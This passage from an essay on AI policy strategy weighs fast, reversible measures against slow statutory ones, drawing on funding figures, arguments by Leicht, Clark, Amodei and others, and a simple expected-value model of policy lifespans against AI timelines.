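Watney's most concrete example is the institute, which he thinks would need about $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's action plan. That is close to the $100 million that Obernolte wanted. He blames the funding gap on inertia and low political salience, and thinks skilled advocates can overcome both. Congress's record with the two codification bills suggests that this will take a while.

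Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety research, security and training grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 35 times the institute's annual budget. These figures cover technical research and training, so they do not measure policy spending. But Coefficient also funds policy work, and critics who objected to a dozen fellows in 2023 are unlikely to be reassured by this growth.

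Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also predicts that the AI boom will produce a surge of new philanthropy. If much of that money comes from people who got rich at AI companies, new policy groups will have more funding than Horizon or CSET ever had, but they will find it harder to convince Republicans that their donors have no agenda.

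## Whether it was right to build fast

Coefficient Giving and the groups it funds now face a choice Biden's officials faced in 2023. They can push for whatever the current government will accept, or spend years building support for policies that would be harder to undo. The better choice depends partly on how soon advanced AI arrives.

### The case for speed

Political agreement rarely lasts, so advocates have reason to use it while it exists. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Democrats, Republicans, IBM, OpenAI and the AI critic Gary Marcus agreed on a surprising amount. *The Time to Regulate AI Is Now* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as a hopeful sign that policymakers were ready to act.

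The technology also moves faster than Congress. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. The best models had gone from solving 2% of a set of real coding problems to solving 49% in a single year. Anthropic added that delay might not produce better laws, because governments that wait tend to get "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". The eighteen months ran out at the end of April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. By then California and New York had passed frontier safety laws, but Congress had not.

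Miles Brundage thought there was less time to act. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, written on the day in December 2024 when OpenAI announced its o3 model, he said that AI better than humans at nearly every cognitive task was almost certain within a few years. He thought decisions made in the next few months would shape how governments controlled it, and that there was no time for "10,000 more papers and 100 more blue-ribbon commissions".

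A policy written quickly can also serve as a prototype after it lapses. Anthropic described its safety policy as a prototype for regulation. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later write into federal law, which he calls "reverse federalism". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and argues that waiting too long is now the greater risk. He acknowledges that the recent jump in capabilities has led OpenAI to back some bills it had not endorsed before.

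Some advocates apply the same reasoning to how they spend their time. The forum post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 model opened a brief window of attention, so an extra hour of persuading policymakers does more good than an extra hour of research.

### The case for patience

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist, made the main argument for patience in Tech Policy Press in December 2024. He argued that rules for models that do not exist yet impose burdens immediately, while their benefits come later and may go unnoticed. To win support for such rules, advocates have to warn of frightening dangers, and policymakers may stop listening if those dangers are slow to arrive. Leicht thinks this happened with AI-designed pathogens. Some officials came to believe the threat was more urgent than it was, and advocates lost credibility when evidence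 suggested that current models posed limited biological risk.

Acting hastily also gives opponents practice. The critics of California's SB 1047 mostly kept fighting it after its sponsors had made large concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and which arguments worked. He was half right, since the later bill, SB 53, was weaker but became law nine months after he wrote.

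Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar lesson from an older episode. In 2019 OpenAI, where he then worked, at first released only part of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Five years later, Clark concluded that OpenAI had predicted the right misuses, but that they came later, with much better models, and did less damage than he had expected. He also suspects that holding the model back led others to build and release equivalents, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. He now prefers to advocate a few ideas that would be good in any future, such as having governments measure what AI can do, which is roughly what the institute does.

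Clark also warned that policy is a ratchet, because governments do not hand back power once they have it, which is the opposite of the fragility claim. But Trump gave up the reporting duty with a signature, so the ratchet describes statutes better than executive orders. Fast, reversible instruments therefore have some merit for anyone who fears mistaken rules.

Dario Amodei has argued for both patience and speed, at different times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains why he was wary of detailed legislation in 2023 and 2024. People often cannot foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. He says that requirements that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of a company's compliance work under a fixed list of safety rules, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Congress also cannot rewrite a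 law as easily as a company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. After Mythos, Amodei called for compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and worried that policy was at least a year behind.

### How each side answers the other

Advocates of speed can reply that waiting for evidence works only if the evidence arrives before the damage. Leicht concedes that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, and that advocates who thought 2023 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

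The complaint that warnings about AI were false alarms is also weaker now. Anthropic warned in about autumn 2023 that models might pose real cyber and weapons risks within two or three years, and Mythos arrived about two and a half years later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had expected slightly too much, while nearly everyone else had expected too little.

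The best reply from those who favored patience is that policy windows reopen, as one did after Mythos. The institute was the main thing that proved useful then, and Leicht had argued in 2024 that building, funding and codifying such institutes would have been a better use of the first window than pushing for binding rules. After Trump returned, Leicht called the 2023 playbook obsolete in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*.

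The two sides disagree much more about rules than about the institute. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) combines their views, proposing that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building up their own capacity.

Even building capacity involves trade-offs, though. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, lists the difficulties each option creates for a busy policymaker. A new institute takes scarce staff from other work, or needs money that other deserving groups also wanted. Voluntary commitments require a few officials to negotiate with companies that have more people and better information. A law uses up the most political favours, and its sponsors then have to defend its effects for years.

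### A simple model

A simple mathematical model makes the trade-off exact, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates. H is the number of years from the decision until advanced AI makes today's policies obsolete.

A fast policy starts at once and yields one unit of value for every year it is in force. Its hazard rate is 0.5, which gives it an average life of two years. The rate applies continuously, so the chance that the policy is still in force after t years is e^(−0.5t). Adding up those chances over H years gives its expected value:

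fast = (1 − e^(−0.5H)) / 0.5

A slow policy takes three years to prepare and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, it also yields one unit a year, but its hazard rate is only 0.1, for an average life of ten years. For any H above three, its expected value is:

slow = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.1(H − 3))) / 0.1

| Years until advanced AI (H) | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.48 |
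| 8 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 3.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.55 |

The fast and slow policies yield the same amount near H = 8. The fast policy yields at most two units, most of them within four years, while the slow policy can yield up to five but takes longer. For a decision made in 2023, the fast policy is therefore better if advanced AI arrives before about 2031.

Current forecasts fall on both sides of that date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) reports that a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 2050 for a different milestone, AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a human.

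Counted from 2023, the dates 2027 and 2050 correspond to H = 4 and H = 27. Someone who thought one of these dates must be right would need to give 2027 a probability of at least 67% to prefer the fast policy. The threshold is high because the slow policy gains more from a long horizon than the fast policy gains from a short one. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most, which is a reason to give 2050 less weight but does not show that 2027 is right.

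An official in 2023 could reasonably have chosen speed while a donor with the same forecast chose patience. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, points out that how much good someone can do in each scenario matters as well as how likely the scenario is. It estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover matter most if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. People who can do the work themselves have the most effect towards the short end of that range, and donors towards the long end, because large sums take time to spend well.

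### Changing the assumptions

In the base model, a lapsed policy never returns. The table shows what happens if lapsed policies can return, or if the fast policy lasts longer. "Return" means a lapsed policy comes back at a rate of 0.25 a year, or after four years on average.

| Version | Fast, H = 4 | Slow, H = 4 | Fast, H = 15 | Slow, H = 15 | Slow overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.00 | 3.49 | About 8 years |
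| Only the fast policy can return | 2.18 | 0.48 | 5.89 | 3.49 | Never |
| Both can return, and advocates can retry a failed slow attempt | 2.18 | 0.53 | 5.89 | 7.97 | About 9.4 years |
| Fast policy's hazard is 0.13 | 3.12 | 0.48 | 6.60 | 3.49 | Never |

If the slow policy has the same chance of revival as the fast one, allowing for revival moves the crossing point by less than a year and a half, so revival alone is not a decisive argument for speed. The prototype argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that a policy that once worked is easier to restore than a new one is to create. The events of 2026 support this claim for testing, since the institute could expand agreements it already had, but not for the reporting duty, which has not returned.

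The last row uses the rate of about 13% a year that earlier research implies for a federal agency facing a hostile president and Congress. This row fits the institute much better than it fits the 2023 order. On these numbers, the institute was worth building quickly whatever one believed about the arrival of advanced AI.

Governments and advocates can also pursue both policies. Together they are worth 2.12 at H = 4 and 5.31 at H = 15, more than either alone. These figures assume that the policies serve the same purpose, so a year with both in force counts only once, that neither affects the other's chances, and that pursuing the second takes no effort away from the first. If effort is split between them and half the effort produces half the result, pursuing both is worth only about the average of the two, though it would still be a hedge for someone who had no idea when advanced AI would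 arrive.

Building fast may also change the slow policy's chance of success. Leicht fears it will lower that chance by provoking opponents, while the Peace Corps example suggests it can raise the chance by creating supporters. Adding the fast policy to the slow one is a mistake only if it cuts the slow policy's chance of success from 50% to below about 23% at H = 15, or below about 31% with an unlimited horizon. Backlash can do that, but only if it is severe. If the fast policy instead raises the chance to 60%, the two policies together are worth about 5.97.

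The model counts every year equally. This assumption is important for people who expect advanced AI soon, because a safety rule may matter mostly in the year when a dangerous AI model appears. If only that year, H, counts, the policies should be compared by their chance of being in force then. At H = 4, that chance is 14% for the fast policy and 45% for the slow one. The slow policy does better as soon as it exists, so a short horizon favours speed only if advanced AI arrives within three years or if the early years are valuable in themselves, as they could be if officials use them to learn how to test AI models.

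### What evidence would fix the numbers

The fast policy's hazard rate is little more than a guess. The 2023 order lasted 448 days. If its hazard was constant, the 95% confidence interval for the average life, based on that single case, runs from four months to 48 years. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of major, disputed executive actions on new technologies, with the dates each began and ended.

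The evidence for the three-year delay is stronger. The institute's supporters have sought a statute for more than two and a half years, and the EU took over three years to pass its AI Act, but California got to SB 53 in nineteen months.

The slow policy's hazard of 0.1 may be too high for a body backed by statute, since past federal agencies closed at an average rate of just under 4% a year. Almost no evidence supports the slow policy's 50% chance of success. A reliable estimate would have to include the campaigns that advocates quietly dropped, which nobody has counted.

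The closest measurement of how often failed proposals return comes from local votes on land conservation. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, estimate that places where a referendum barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed. So advocates often try again after a near miss, but far from always. Local votes on parkland are also very different from votes in Congress on AI.

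Backlash is even harder to measure, because measuring it requires comparing how the same proposal fares in similar places with and without an earlier, faster policy. California provides only one side of that comparison, because nobody can observe what its legislators would have passed without SB 1047.

The least certain number in the model may be the value of a year of policy, which is assumed to be the same for the fast policy and the slow one. Outsiders do not know what Commerce learned from its one survey, so a year of the reporting duty may have been worth as much as a year of the institute's testing, or almost nothing.
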